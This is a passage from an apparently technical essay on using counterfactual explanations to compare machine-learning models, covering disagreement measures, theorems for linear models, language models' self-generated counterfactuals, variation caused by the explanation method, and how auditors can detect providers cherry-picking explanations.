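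If two models have different exact counterfactuals for the same case, they also give different predictions for some input. If they agree on the whole test set, that input lies outside it. *Understanding Prediction Discrepancies in Machine Learning Classifiers* (Renard, Laugel and Detyniecki, 2021) defines the disagreement of a pool of similarly accurate models as the region of the input space where at least two of them give different labels, whether or not any known case lies there. In the loan example, this region covers half the rows of the table, although ambiguity and discrepancy, measured on the test set, are both zero.

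The proof also conflicts with a suggestion by Artelt and colleagues that if two classifiers perform different computations, their counterfactuals differ even though their output may be the same. This can happen if "the same output" means the same labels on a test set, as in the loan example. But if the labels match on every allowed input, the exact counterfactuals match too, however different the computations are.

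Exact counterfactuals can also establish where two models agree. Both models reject every allowed input closer to the applicant than the nearer of their two counterfactuals. In the loan example, neither model will approve her for any combination of changes to her income and savings that totals less than 1.

### The limits of the guarantee

The converse of the result is false, because two models can share exact counterfactuals for one person and still disagree about other inputs. Suppose a third model approves anyone with an income of at least 4 and savings of at least 1. For the applicant at (3, 2), who already meets the savings requirement, both this model and model 1 have the counterfactual (4, 2). For someone at (3, 0), model 1's counterfactual is (4, 0) and the third model's is (4, 1). A person's exact counterfactuals depend only on the labels of inputs no farther away than the nearest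 approved one, so models that share them may differ in any way on inputs farther away.

The guarantee does not hold for approximate search, because the proof requires $m_g$ to be the true smallest distance, and a search that stops at an approved point gives only an upper bound on it. Suppose the two models are identical and both approve incomes of at least 4. If one search stops at (4, 2) and the other at (4.3, 2.6), the counterfactuals differ even though the models agree on every input.

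A simple precaution is to run each model on the other's counterfactual. If the labels differ, the models disagree about that point, however the generator found it. If the labels match, the difference between the counterfactuals may have come from the search, and both searches may also have missed a real disagreement closer to the applicant. Exact counterfactuals remove this doubt, because the two models' sets of them are the same if and only if each model approves every counterfactual in the other's set.

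A proof about one of the models can be enough to show that they disagree. If a solver proves that model 2 rejects every allowed input within a distance of 1.5, then the models disagree about any of those inputs that model 1 approves, even one found by a rough search.

Ties can also produce different counterfactuals for models that agree. If both models have the same 19 exact counterfactuals and the generator picks one at random for each model, the picks will usually differ. A generator can avoid this by ranking all possible inputs in a fixed order and returning the highest-ranked of the tied ones. Then, if the returned counterfactuals differ, the models disagree about at least one of them.

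The constraints also affect which disagreements can appear. If the generator may return only cases from the test set, and the models agree on the whole test set, then every allowed input has the same label under both models and the exact counterfactuals are the same. In the loan example, if the nearest approved case in the test set is at (4, 4), the generator returns (4, 4) for both models. Pawelczyk and colleagues illustrate a similar case to argue for data-supported advice. In their illustration, this advice still works after the bank changes models, but sparse advice doesn't.

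That is an advantage for someone who wants reliable advice, but it hides that one model uses only income and the other only savings. The rows without cases may also fill up later. An applicant who finds better-paid work and saves nothing more moves from (3, 2) to (4, 2), and when she applies again, she is a real case of a kind missing from the test set.

### Measuring the difference

Artelt and colleagues compare two counterfactuals feature by feature, taking the absolute difference for each feature. In the loan example, this is 1 for income and 2 for savings. They also propose two single-number summaries. One is the Euclidean distance between the counterfactuals, which here is $\sqrt{1^2+2^2}$, or about 2.24. The other is the cosine of the angle between the changes the two models require. Model 1 requires (1, 0) and model 2 requires (0, 2), which are at right angles, so the cosine is 0.

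Artelt and colleagues point out that the angle ignores the lengths of the changes. They consider it more interesting if different features have to change than if the same features have to change slightly more. The cosine is also easier to compare across people because it always lies between −1 and 1. The angle has to be measured between the changes, but one of their formulas uses the counterfactuals themselves, as arrows from the origin. That formula would put (4, 2) and (3, 4) only 27° apart, a figure that depends on where the zero of each scale is. A later version fixes this by subtracting the original input first, though rescaling one feature can still change the angle.

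A third approach is to look only at which features change. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, designed a measure of this kind to compare generators on a single model, but it can equally compare two models with a single generator. If $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the sets of features that two counterfactuals change, then

$$\text{feature disagreement of } a \text{ with } b=\frac{|E_a\setminus E_b|}{|E_a|}$$

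Feature disagreement is the share of the features changed by counterfactual $a$ that counterfactual $b$ does not change. In one of Brughmans and colleagues' examples, from census data, one counterfactual changes ten features and another changes seven, with five in common. The feature disagreement is 5/10, or 50%, in one direction and 2/7, or 29%, in the other. The more familiar Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared features by the number in either set, is 5/12 in both directions. They prefer feature disagreement because it can differ by direction.

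Feature disagreement ignores how a feature changes. If one model would approve an applicant with fewer credit cards and another would approve her with more, the measure is zero, even though the two counterfactuals give opposite advice. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) defines sign agreement, a measure for feature attributions that also requires each top feature's contribution to have the same direction in both explanations. The same idea applies to counterfactuals, but measures that compare how two explanations rank features don't, because a counterfactual doesn't rank them.

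### Testing one model's counterfactual on another

A counterfactual is an input, so one model's counterfactual can be tested on another model. A feature attribution is not an input, so Apicella and colleagues, who compare models by their attributions, can measure only how similar two attributions are.

Pawelczyk and colleagues measure cross-model validity by generating counterfactuals for a model $f$ and calculating the share that a similarly accurate model $g$ labels the same way as $f$. To measure counterfactual disagreement, the calculation should include only people whom both models reject. If $g$ already approves someone whom $f$ rejects, that person's counterfactual can easily be valid for $g$ without showing that the models agree.

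*Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (Black, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2021) uses a related measure, the invalidation rate, which is the probability that a model retrained under slightly different conditions, such as another random seed, gives a counterfactual a different label. With a single straight boundary, a larger change makes the counterfactual more likely to keep its label, because a point further past the boundary is less likely to end up on the wrong side when the boundary moves a little. But the boundary of a neural network can bend or have several parts, so moving away from one part may bring the point closer to another.

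When there are many models, cross-model validity is usually a matter of degree. The survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024) defines a counterfactual as robust to model multiplicity if it is valid for some subset of the models, so a claim of robustness means little unless the subset is specified. Ordinary generators are not designed for this kind of robustness. *Counterfactual Explanations and Model Multiplicity* (Leofante, Botoeva and Rajani, 2023) shows that, for neural networks, their counterfactuals are often invalid for other, equally good models.

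### When the measures conflict

The measures can rank the same conflicts quite differently. Each row of this table shows two models that reject the applicant at (3, 2) and their exact counterfactuals under Euclidean distance.

| The two rules for approval | Counterfactuals | Distance apart | Angle between changes | Changed features | Valid for the other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income ≥ 4; savings ≥ 4 | (4, 2); (3, 4) | 2.24 | 90° | Different | Neither |
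| Income ≥ 4; income ≥ 7 | (4, 2); (7, 2) | 3 | 0° | Same | Only (7, 2) |
| Income ≥ 4; income ≥ 4 or savings ≥ 2.5 | (4, 2); (3, 2.5) | 1.12 | 90° | Different | Only (4, 2) |
| 10 × income + 9 × savings ≥ 66.1; 9 × income + 10 × savings ≥ 65.1 | (4, 2.9); (3.9, 3) | 0.14 | 6° | Same | Neither |

The largest conflict by distance is between the models with income thresholds of 4 and 7. But both models use income in the same way and differ only in how strict they are, so the angle is zero and the changed features are the same.

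The two weighted sums have counterfactuals that are nearly identical by distance and angle and change the same features, but neither counterfactual is valid for the other model, just as in the loan example. Model 1's counterfactual, (4, 2.9), scores 65.0 on Model 2, 0.1 short of the threshold, and Model 2's counterfactual, (3.9, 3), falls short by the same amount on Model 1. By the proof above, whenever each model has a single exact counterfactual and the two are equally far from the applicant, either the counterfactuals coincide or each is invalid for the other model, even if they are very close together.

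Cross-model validity therefore shows whether advice for one model would work for the other. If the advice fails, however, this measure can't show whether the change was slightly too small or the models rely on different features. The angle and the changed features are better for distinguishing these cases, but they can't show whether the advice would work, since models with income thresholds of 4 and 7 look the same by both measures.

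The extra change needed to satisfy both models helps to identify near misses. Pawelczyk and colleagues compare the smallest change that leads both models to approve a person with the smallest change that works for one of them alone. For the weighted sums, the smallest joint change has a length of 1.347, compared with 1.345 for either model alone. In the loan example, the applicant would have to reach (4, 4), a change of 2.24 instead of 1 or 2. Pawelczyk and colleagues call the extra change *negative surprise*, because a person who followed the advice for one model may discover that the bank now uses another.

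There may be no single change that would lead both models to approve. Jabbari notes that the person's budget may be too small, or the models may have no approved input in common. For instance, one model might approve only loans of up to three years, and the other only loans of five years or more.

### What linear models' counterfactuals reveal

For linear classifiers, Artelt and colleagues prove two theorems about the relation between counterfactuals and the models' weights. They consider models that approve an input $x$ when the weighted sum $w\cdot x$ is positive, where $w$ is a list of weights scaled to have length 1. The boundary of such a model passes through the origin. The nearest point on it is

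$$x_{\mathrm{cf}}=x-(w\cdot x)\,w$$

so the change from $x$ runs along the line of $w$, at right angles to the boundary. (Strictly, the applicant has to go very slightly past this point.)

The first theorem states that the angle between the weights of two models equals the angle between the changes they require:

$$\cos\angle(w,w_*)=\frac{(x_{\mathrm{cf}}-x)\cdot(x_{\mathrm{cf}*}-x)}{\lVert x_{\mathrm{cf}}-x\rVert\,\lVert x_{\mathrm{cf}*}-x\rVert}$$

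Here $w_*$ and $x_{\mathrm{cf}*}$ belong to the second model. Someone who can't see either model's weights can still work out the angle between the two weight vectors from each model's exact counterfactual for the same applicant.

Artelt and colleagues state the theorem for any data point, but it holds only if both models give that point the same label. The change is $-(w\cdot x)\,w$. It points in the direction of $w$ if the model rejects $x$, because $w\cdot x$ is then negative, and in the opposite direction if the model approves $x$. If the two models label $x$ differently, the formula therefore gives the cosine the wrong sign, and weights 6° apart seem to be 174° apart. Their definition avoids this problem because it uses only inputs that both models label correctly.

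The second theorem limits how far apart the counterfactuals can be:

$$\lVert x_{\mathrm{cf}}-x_{\mathrm{cf}*}\rVert\le\sqrt{8}\,\lVert x\rVert\,\sqrt{1-\cos\angle(w,w_*)}$$

If the weights are similar, the limit is small. To apply it to the loan example, we must move the origin to (4, 4), where the two boundaries cross. The applicant is then at (−1, −2), which is $\sqrt5$ from the origin. The weights are at right angles, so the limit is $\sqrt{8}\times\sqrt5$, or about 6.3, and the actual distance is 2.24. For the two weighted sums, the limit is 0.28 and the actual distance is 0.14.

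With only two features, the distance between the two counterfactuals is exactly $\lVert x\rVert$ times the sine of the angle between the weights. So the same two models give counterfactuals that are further apart for an applicant further from the point where the models' boundaries cross, even though the angle between the changes is the same. The average distance between counterfactuals therefore depends on which applicants are in the sample as well as on the models.

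Parallel boundaries never cross, so no choice of origin works for the models with income thresholds of 4 and 7. Their weights are identical, which would make the limit zero, but their counterfactuals are 3 apart. The first theorem still correctly gives an angle of zero for them.

Artelt and colleagues consider the first theorem relevant to nonlinear models too, because a curved boundary is roughly straight over a short distance. But the angle then describes the boundaries only near the two counterfactuals, and it can differ for another applicant. To save time, they also suggest replacing each counterfactual with a step along the gradient of the model's score, so that computing the angle requires only two gradients. This is exact for linear models, but for a nonlinear model, the direction in which the score rises fastest at the input may not lead to the nearest point on the boundary.

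The first theorem also depends on Euclidean distance. With Manhattan distance, only the feature with the larger weight changes, so the model that weights income by 10 and savings by 9 has the counterfactual (4.81, 2), and the one with the weights reversed has (3, 3.81). The changes are 90° apart and have no feature in common, although the weights are only 6° apart. The models disagree about both points, as the proof requires for at least one of them. But the distance measure determines whether they seem to decide on almost the same grounds or on completely different ones.

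## What a counterfactual shows about how a model decides

When two models reject the same applicant but have different counterfactuals for her, it is natural to say that they reason differently. Artelt and colleagues come close to this when they write of differences between models' "internal prediction rules". Whether counterfactuals support such a claim depends on what "reasoning" means. It could mean:

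- the input-output rule, which is the label the model gives to each possible input;
- the features the rule depends on, which are those that can change the label of at least one input while every other feature stays the same;
- the internal computation, which is the series of steps that leads from the input to the label.

Suppose one program approves an applicant if her income is at least £40,000. A second program adds her savings to her income, subtracts the savings again and compares the result with £40,000. A third looks up her income in a stored list of approved incomes. All three follow the same rule, which depends only on income, although the second program uses savings in its computation.

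Researchers don't always distinguish these meanings. Black and colleagues define procedural multiplicity by the models' decision surfaces, which are part of the rule, but Apicella and colleagues describe it as models relying on different internal mechanisms.

### From counterfactuals to rules and computations

If two models have different exact counterfactuals for the same applicant, they label at least one input differently, so their rules differ. Their computations must differ too, because a deterministic program that goes through the same steps on the same input always produces the same label. But the difference may only be that one model uses an income threshold of 4 and the other uses 7, which most people would call the same reasoning with a stricter standard.

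But two models can have the same counterfactuals and still decide in different ways. The three programs above give every input the same label, so their exact counterfactuals are identical for every applicant, and we couldn't distinguish the programs by comparing any number of them.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models' explanations of themselves, discusses an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identified in 2020. The assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The same internal computation does guarantee the same predictions, but the converse is false because different computations can also produce the same predictions.

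The distinction between rule and computation also helps explain Artelt and colleagues' remark that classifiers which "intrinsically" compute differently have different counterfactuals. The remark appears in a passage on scoring how interesting each input is for comparing two models. One condition is that the score is zero for every input exactly when the models are the same function or one reverses every label of the other. A function is defined by its outputs, whatever steps produce them. So "computation" probably means the rule here, which would make the remark reasonable for models as a whole.

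Comparing computations requires looking inside the models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) discusses probes, which are small classifiers that try to read a fact from another model's internal numbers. An accurate probe shows that the numbers contain the fact, but the model may not use it. For example, a probe could recover an applicant's savings from the second program, even though savings never affect the program's label.

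*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools that read the activations inside a language model. An AI agent had to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change the model's behaviour, and none of the tools made its predictions better than reading the conversation alone. The tools may still help with questions that editing the prompt can't answer, but anyone who wants to know the rule a model follows can run the edited prompt.

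### Which features the rule depends on

An exact counterfactual shows that the model's rule depends on every feature the counterfactual changes. Suppose a model's nearest counterfactual for an applicant raises her income and lowers her debt. If we undo the change in debt, the result is closer to her original application, so the model must still reject it. So once her income is raised, lowering her debt changes the decision from rejection to approval. The same reasoning applies to income. This reasoning holds only if the constraints allow applications with just some of the changes, and if undoing a change always reduces the distance, as it does with Euclidean and Manhattan distance.

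A counterfactual found by an approximate search may include changes that make no difference to the decision. In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) exclude such changes by defining a counterfactual explanation as a set of features that changes the decision when all of them are set to preset alternative values, such as the average, but not when only some of them are.

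The features that a counterfactual leaves unchanged may matter too, because the applicant may already meet the model's requirements for them. If one model's exact counterfactual changes only income and another's changes only savings, we know that the first model depends on income and the second on savings, but not whether the first ignores savings. To show that it does, we would need a proof that no change in savings ever alters its label, or at least tests on many different applicants.

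Artelt and colleagues compared counterfactuals for many inputs in cases where they knew which feature should matter. In one test, a threshold on one feature could separate the two classes in the first batch of data, but the second batch also required another feature. They fitted a classifier to the first batch, adapted it to the second, and generated counterfactuals under both versions for 200 points between the classes. The counterfactuals changed significantly in the second feature. In another test, they split house-price data by the level of nitric oxides in the air and refitted a linear model after adding the second part. The counterfactuals from before and after refitting differed almost only in the nitric oxide level. These are simple tests with large, deliberate changes in the data, but they show that the comparison can find a change in how a model uses a feature. The results on data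 from phone motion sensors looked plausible, but there was no known answer to check them against.

### Scores and decisions

Feature attributions can differ between two models that follow the same rule, because they usually explain scores instead of decisions. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give an example with three yes-or-no features, each worth 1 if present and 0 if absent. The system approves a case if this score is at least 1:

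$$A_1 + A_2 + 10A_1A_3 + 10A_2A_3$$

A case with all three features scores 22. SHAP calculates how much each feature adds to the score, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. In the order $A_1, A_2, A_3$, they add 1, 1 and 20. The averages over all six orders are 6, 6 and 10, so $A_3$ appears to be the most important feature, even though it never affects the decision. It adds nothing unless $A_1$ or $A_2$ is present, and either of those is already enough for approval.

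The table compares this system with a simpler one that drops the last two terms, and with another example from Fernández-Loría and colleagues. All three systems use a threshold of 1, and the explanations are for a case with all three features.

| Score | Approves if | SHAP values for the score | SHAP values for the decision | What would reverse the approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A_1 + A_2 + 10A_1A_3 + 10A_2A_3$ | $A_1$ or $A_2$ is present | 6, 6, 10 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Removing both $A_1$ and $A_2$ |
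| $A_1 + A_2$ | $A_1$ or $A_2$ is present | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Removing both $A_1$ and $A_2$ |
| $A_1A_2$ | Both are present | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Removing either one |

The first two systems give every input the same label, so they share all their counterfactuals, but their SHAP values for the score are very different. One remedy is to apply SHAP to the decision, counting approval as 1 and rejection as 0, which correctly gives $A_3$ no weight. However, the last system then gets the same values, although it follows a different rule. The values show that $A_1$ and $A_2$ matter equally, but not whether a case needs one of them or both.

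Differences in scores can still matter if the threshold changes. If it rises from 1 to 2, a case with only $A_1$ and $A_3$ scores 11 in the first system and 1 in the second, so only the first still approves it. Counterfactuals at the old threshold would not have revealed this difference. Fernández-Loría and colleagues also point out that a decision can depend on more than a model's score. For example, a lender may accept a high risk of default if the interest rate is high enough. A comparison of how two lenders would treat an applicant should therefore use counterfactuals for their complete decision procedures.

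### When the nearest change is meaningless

Counterfactuals can differ for reasons that seem to have little to do with how models handle ordinary inputs. Artelt and colleagues warn that the closest counterfactual is "very often an adversarial" example, such as an image with a change too faint to notice.

This can happen even in a simple image classifier. Suppose its score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 1 or −1. If each pixel changes by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 100. The Euclidean distance between the original and changed images is $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.01^2} = 1$. Changing one pixel from black to white covers the same distance but changes the score by only 1. The nearest counterfactual is therefore a faint pattern across the whole image. If two classifiers for cats and dogs have different patterns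 of this kind, we can't infer that one relies on the ears and the other on the tail.

One reply is that the label does change, so the model's rule depends on the faint pattern. Anyone assessing whether an attacker could fool the model needs to know this. If two models have different adversarial examples, and at least one of those examples does not change the other model's label, then their rules also differ. But that difference may be a poor guide to which model would do better on ordinary photographs.

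The other common reply is to require data support, so that the generator considers only realistic inputs. This removes many meaningless changes. It also addresses a concern that Madsen and colleagues raise about altered inputs in general. A model's response to an input unlike anything in its training data shows how it extrapolates, which may differ from how it uses the same feature in familiar cases. They train their own language model on text with missing words, so that removing a word later produces a familiar kind of input, but most classifiers are not trained this way.

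A generator that produces only counterfactuals supported by the data can hide the differences between models that agree on all known cases. The most useful inputs for comparing models are probably those that are missing from the data but could easily occur, such as an applicant with a higher income and unchanged savings. An autoencoder has to estimate from the existing records whether such an applicant is realistic, and may be wrong. Somebody who knows the bank's customers could correct it.

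Artelt and colleagues regard closeness as less important for plausible counterfactuals, which are usually not the closest ones. Comparing two models does not require closeness. If one model approves a realistic altered application and the other rejects it, their rules differ for that application, whether or not a closer counterfactual exists.

### Asking a language model for its own counterfactuals

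A language model can serve as a classifier if the prompt asks it to choose from a fixed set of labels, and it can also write its own counterfactuals. After it labels a film review negative, for example, a user can ask for the smallest edit that would lead it to answer positive. The user can then check whether the model labels the edited review positive in a new conversation. An early study, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), found that the accuracy of such explanations depended heavily on the model and the dataset.

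Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven models on six datasets. With a simple prompt, the models' edits to sentences from film reviews produced the intended label in 42% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. For school maths problems, each model had to revise a problem so that its own answer would become a particular number, and none succeeded more than 13% of the time. In one case, a Llama model correctly answered 16 and then had to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25. The correct answer to the revised problem was 22, and the model answered 26.

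The test has to take place in a new conversation, because the earlier messages show which number the model is supposed to reach. When the original problem and the request for a revision stayed in the conversation, one Mistral model's success rate on the maths problems rose from 0% to 86%.

Minimality is harder to test, because nobody can check every possible edit to a text. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by using tasks with few possible inputs. In one, the model predicts from a person's age and education whether they earn more than \$50,000. The researchers asked each of seven models about all 1,920 combinations of 80 ages and 24 levels of education. From the answers, they could find the smallest changes that would flip each prediction. They did the same for tasks about house prices and heart disease.

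When asked only for a counterfactual, the models usually gave valid ones that changed far more than necessary. On average, only 2.9% matched an exact counterfactual. OpenAI's o3 always gave a valid answer, but when asked what would make it predict a house price above \$1.5 million, it chose the largest possible house with the most rooms and floors 46% of the time. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models tended to change too little to alter the prediction. Validity on the income task fell from 97% to 36%, and exact matches across all tasks rose only to 15%.

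Unstable labels don't explain most of these failures. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question 50 times for one Llama model, and 91% of its invalid counterfactuals failed under every version. Trouble measuring distance doesn't fully explain them either, since o3 always identified the closest of four candidates in a separate test. The researchers also read 30 samples of a DeepSeek model's written reasoning and found that it never explicitly tried to predict its own answers and often treated the task as a question about some other model. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

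Larger models seem better at editing a text so that their own label for it changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) compared ten Llama and Qwen models on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The smallest models changed their own label in 4% to 51% of cases, depending on the model family and task, and the largest in 87% to 94%. Each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points. But the study measured only how much of the original text remained, so it doesn't show that the edits were as small as possible.

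Kalyvas and colleagues also found that an explanation can look better while becoming less accurate. When they told the models to name the important words first and then change only those, the edits were generally smaller and closer to the evidence people had marked as relevant, but they tended to change the label less often.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that valid counterfactuals were rarer for clinical questions. Of 900 counterfactuals from six models, 25% were valid. The rate for MedGemma, a medical model, was about 65%, so the other five averaged about 17%. To be valid, a counterfactual had to change the answer without altering the case too broadly, which is a stricter standard than a change of label alone. Still, the most common failure was that the clinical answer stayed the same.

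Many of the models in these studies are well behind the current best, so their exact success rates are out of date. Kalyvas and colleagues' results suggest that validity has probably improved. Minimality may have improved less, because Mayne and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's general ability and its performance on their task.

A model's report about itself is weaker evidence than a query because it only predicts what the model would do. For example, Karvonen and colleagues noticed that a Gemma model misdescribed the range of a function in a piece of code in 26 of 30 answers. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30. Repeating the question matters because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* stresses, a language model can respond differently to the same input, so a single changed answer could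 be chance.

To test whether a model has an advantage in predicting itself, Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. The models learned to predict each other as well as they predicted themselves. This result gives no reason to trust a model's account of itself over an account from an outsider who has studied the same evidence.

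Such accounts can still be useful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted a language model's behaviour with and without seeing its explanations. The explanations eliminated 11% to 36.5% of prediction errors, depending on the model. This is compatible with Mayne and colleagues' results, because an explanation can correctly identify which features matter without locating the boundary.

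If two language models both label a review negative but suggest different edits to change that label, the suggestions alone are poor evidence that the models follow different rules, because either model may have misjudged which edit would work. But the suggestions are an easy source of edits to test directly on both models. If one edit reliably changes the first model's label and reliably leaves the second's unchanged, the models do follow different rules, whichever model suggested the edit.

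## Disagreement caused by the explanation method

The applicant whose score is $2a + b$ had three correct counterfactuals under a single model, and real data gives similar results. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) lists the counterfactuals that several generators found for one person whom a credit model had rejected. DiCE changed only the person's other investments, while SEDC changed only whether the person had a bank account. So before we attribute a difference between two models' counterfactuals to the models, we need to know how much difference the method produces by itself.

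### Ten generators on the same model

Brughmans and colleagues measured this on 40 tabular datasets. For each dataset, they trained a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees that vote) and a neural network. They then explained 200 test cases under each model with 12 methods. Ten were counterfactual generators, including four versions of an algorithm called NICE. The other two were SHAP and Anchors. Anchors searches for a simple rule that is enough to determine the model's label. This gave 40 × 2 × 200 × 12 = 192,000 explanations.

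Their measure of feature disagreement compares two explanations at a time. Two further measures describe what a provider could do with a whole set of them. If $F$ is the set of all features and $E_1, \dots, E_n$ are the sets of features that the explanations change, then

$$\text{exclusion}=\frac{|F\setminus(E_1\cap\dots\cap E_n)|}{|F|},\qquad \text{span}=\frac{|E_1\cup\dots\cup E_n|}{|F|}$$

Exclusion is the share of features that at least one explanation leaves out, and span is the share that at least one includes. In the census example, the data has 14 features. One counterfactual changes ten of them and another changes seven. Twelve features appear in at least one counterfactual, so the span is 12/14, or 86%. Five appear in both, so the other nine are missing from at least one, and the exclusion is 9/14, or 64%. (The paper gives 57%, which doesn't match its table.) A provider that could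 choose among all the generators could keep any feature out of this person's explanation and put in any feature except capital losses.

On average, 99.6% of features were left out by at least one of the ten generators, and 62% (random forest) or 63% (neural network) were included by at least one. The first figure makes the generators seem to disagree more than they do, because even a single counterfactual leaves out every feature it doesn't change. The version of NICE that aims for few changes altered only about 15% of the features, so it alone excludes about 85%. Still, hardly any feature appeared in every counterfactual. If one generator changed a feature that a bank would rather not mention, another generator nearly always did not.

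The span ranged from about 20% on a chess dataset to 100% on several others. It was 58–59% for the six generators that aim for plausible counterfactuals and 36–37% for the four that aim only for closeness or few changes. The span was larger in the first group partly because plausible counterfactuals tend to change more features, and partly because the group had more generators.

The table gives the feature disagreement for three pairs of generators, averaged over the random forests.

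| First generator | Second generator | Changed by the first but not the second | Changed by the second but not the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE, aiming for closeness | NICE, aiming for few changes | 17% | 8% |
| DiCE | NICE, aiming for closeness | 55% | 54% |
| GeCo | NICE, aiming for few changes | 73% | 43% |

GeCo changes 74% of all features on average, so it inevitably changes many that a sparser generator does not. The disagreement in the middle row is more striking because both generators are designed to stay close to the input. In *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, Stefanowski (2026) also notes that very similar generators can give significantly different counterfactuals, and that no generator is best by every criterion.

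The type of model had little effect on how much the generators disagreed with one another. Datasets with a high span for the random forest also had a high span for the neural network, with a correlation above 99%. The two models' counterfactuals may still have differed.

### The same method with a new random seed

Even a single generator can cause disagreement if its search involves chance. Goethals and colleagues cite tests in which several generators gave inconsistent counterfactuals when each was rerun with the same model, input and settings.

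*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such reruns on feature attributions. SHAP estimates how much a feature contributes to a prediction by replacing its value with values from a sample of other cases, called the background. The researchers kept the model and the input fixed, drew five random backgrounds of 100 cases each, and compared every pair of the resulting explanations. For one type of neural network, the most important feature differed in 4.4% of pairs on a small German credit dataset and 42.9% of pairs on a much larger credit dataset.

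For one applicant in the German dataset, two of the five runs had none of their three most important features in common. The network gave a 94% probability that this applicant was a bad credit risk. In one run, the top three features were the size of the loan, its duration and the applicant's existing credits. In the other, they were savings, the state of the checking account and credit history. This is an extreme case, since the typical applicant in the dataset had three features that stayed in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

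The attributions themselves changed only slightly. Across the five runs, the share for savings ranged from 0.028 to 0.065 and the share for loan size from 0.018 to 0.088. When several features have similar shares, small changes can reorder them. A researcher who looked only at the numerical distance between explanations would have thought they were stable.

On the larger credit dataset, raising the background sample from 100 to 1,600 cases cut the proportion of pairs with different top threes from 49% to 19%. Summarising the training data by cluster centres also made the reruns much more consistent, but consistent results can still be poor approximations. The results often differed from those obtained with the full training data. With a decision tree, the top three differed from the full-data result in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random backgrounds.

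These rates are for SHAP and may not hold for counterfactuals, but the same experimental design can be used for both. Hwang and colleagues varied the seed used to train the model while keeping the explainer's settings fixed, then did the reverse. Retraining the model generally changed the explanations more on the two smaller datasets, while rerunning SHAP changed them more on the two larger ones, so we can't assume in advance that either source of disagreement is negligible.

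### Choosing a convenient explanation

A bank with several correct counterfactuals can give an applicant whichever one suits the bank. Goethals and colleagues describe how it can find a convenient one without changing the model, by switching to another method, adjusting the settings, or rerunning a random search until it produces something suitable. In DiCE, for example, removing gender from the list of features that may change ensures that no counterfactual mentions it.

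They also consider why a provider might do this. A bank could hide discrimination, or discourage applicants it doesn't want by giving them advice that is hard to follow. A recruitment platform could tell a rejected candidate to learn Python and show an advertisement for a course. These scenarios are hypothetical, but in all of them the explanation can be accurate about the model.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) formally defines cherry-picking. A provider has a set of models, a set of generators and a rule for ranking the counterfactuals they produce. A counterfactual given to a person is cherry-picked if another ranks higher for that person under the provider's real rule. This is difficult to check because an auditor sees only the rule the provider discloses.

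In their example, a model rejects a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Two of the available counterfactuals are:

| Changes | Number of changes | Distance after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €28,000, male | 2 | 1.044 |
| Income of €26,000, permanent job, aged 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

If the bank's rule is to make as few changes as possible, it should give her the first counterfactual, which reveals that gender matters. But it can instead give her the second and say that it ranks counterfactuals by distance. Distance is a respectable criterion, and the bank's statement doesn't show that it chose this criterion after seeing the results.

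### What an auditor can detect

Hinns and colleagues prove that an auditor who sees only the explanations cannot detect cherry-picking if the model, generator and ranking rule could be anything, because any counterfactual could be the best one for some combination of the three. This result depends heavily on the assumption, and real auditors usually know something about the model. A second result shows how they can use that knowledge. Suppose a bank says its model is linear, but its explanations imply that a higher income helps men and hurts women. No linear model of income and gender behaves like this, so the bank's description must be false. This check can detect a false description of the model, but not cherry-picking among true explanations.

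An auditor who finds a single better counterfactual proves that the reported one was cherry-picked. Clearing the provider is harder, because the auditor must rule out every alternative, and there may be far too many to check.

In the experiments, the researchers acted as a provider who explained a random forest's predictions on census data. For each person, the provider ran DiCE's random search with ten seeds and avoided any counterfactual that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had more help than in the theorem, including the model, the code and the seeds. When the provider claimed to choose the closest counterfactual, the auditor could find closer ones and show that the claim was false. When the provider claimed to choose the one with the fewest changes, the auditor found nothing wrong in the first ten cases, because enough counterfactuals tied for the fewest changes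 to hide the selection. Eight of the first 100 cases revealed it. If 8% is typical, an audit of ten random cases would miss the selection about 43% of the time (0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.43).

Average quality is an even weaker signal, because a biased selection of counterfactuals often looks no worse than an honest one. DiCE's random search replaces one feature with values from other cases, then two, and so on, and stops at the first set of changes that alters the label. Hinns and colleagues ran it with and without a ban on changing sensitive features, using 100 seeds. In 25 of the 100 comparisons, the counterfactuals with the ban needed fewer changes on average.

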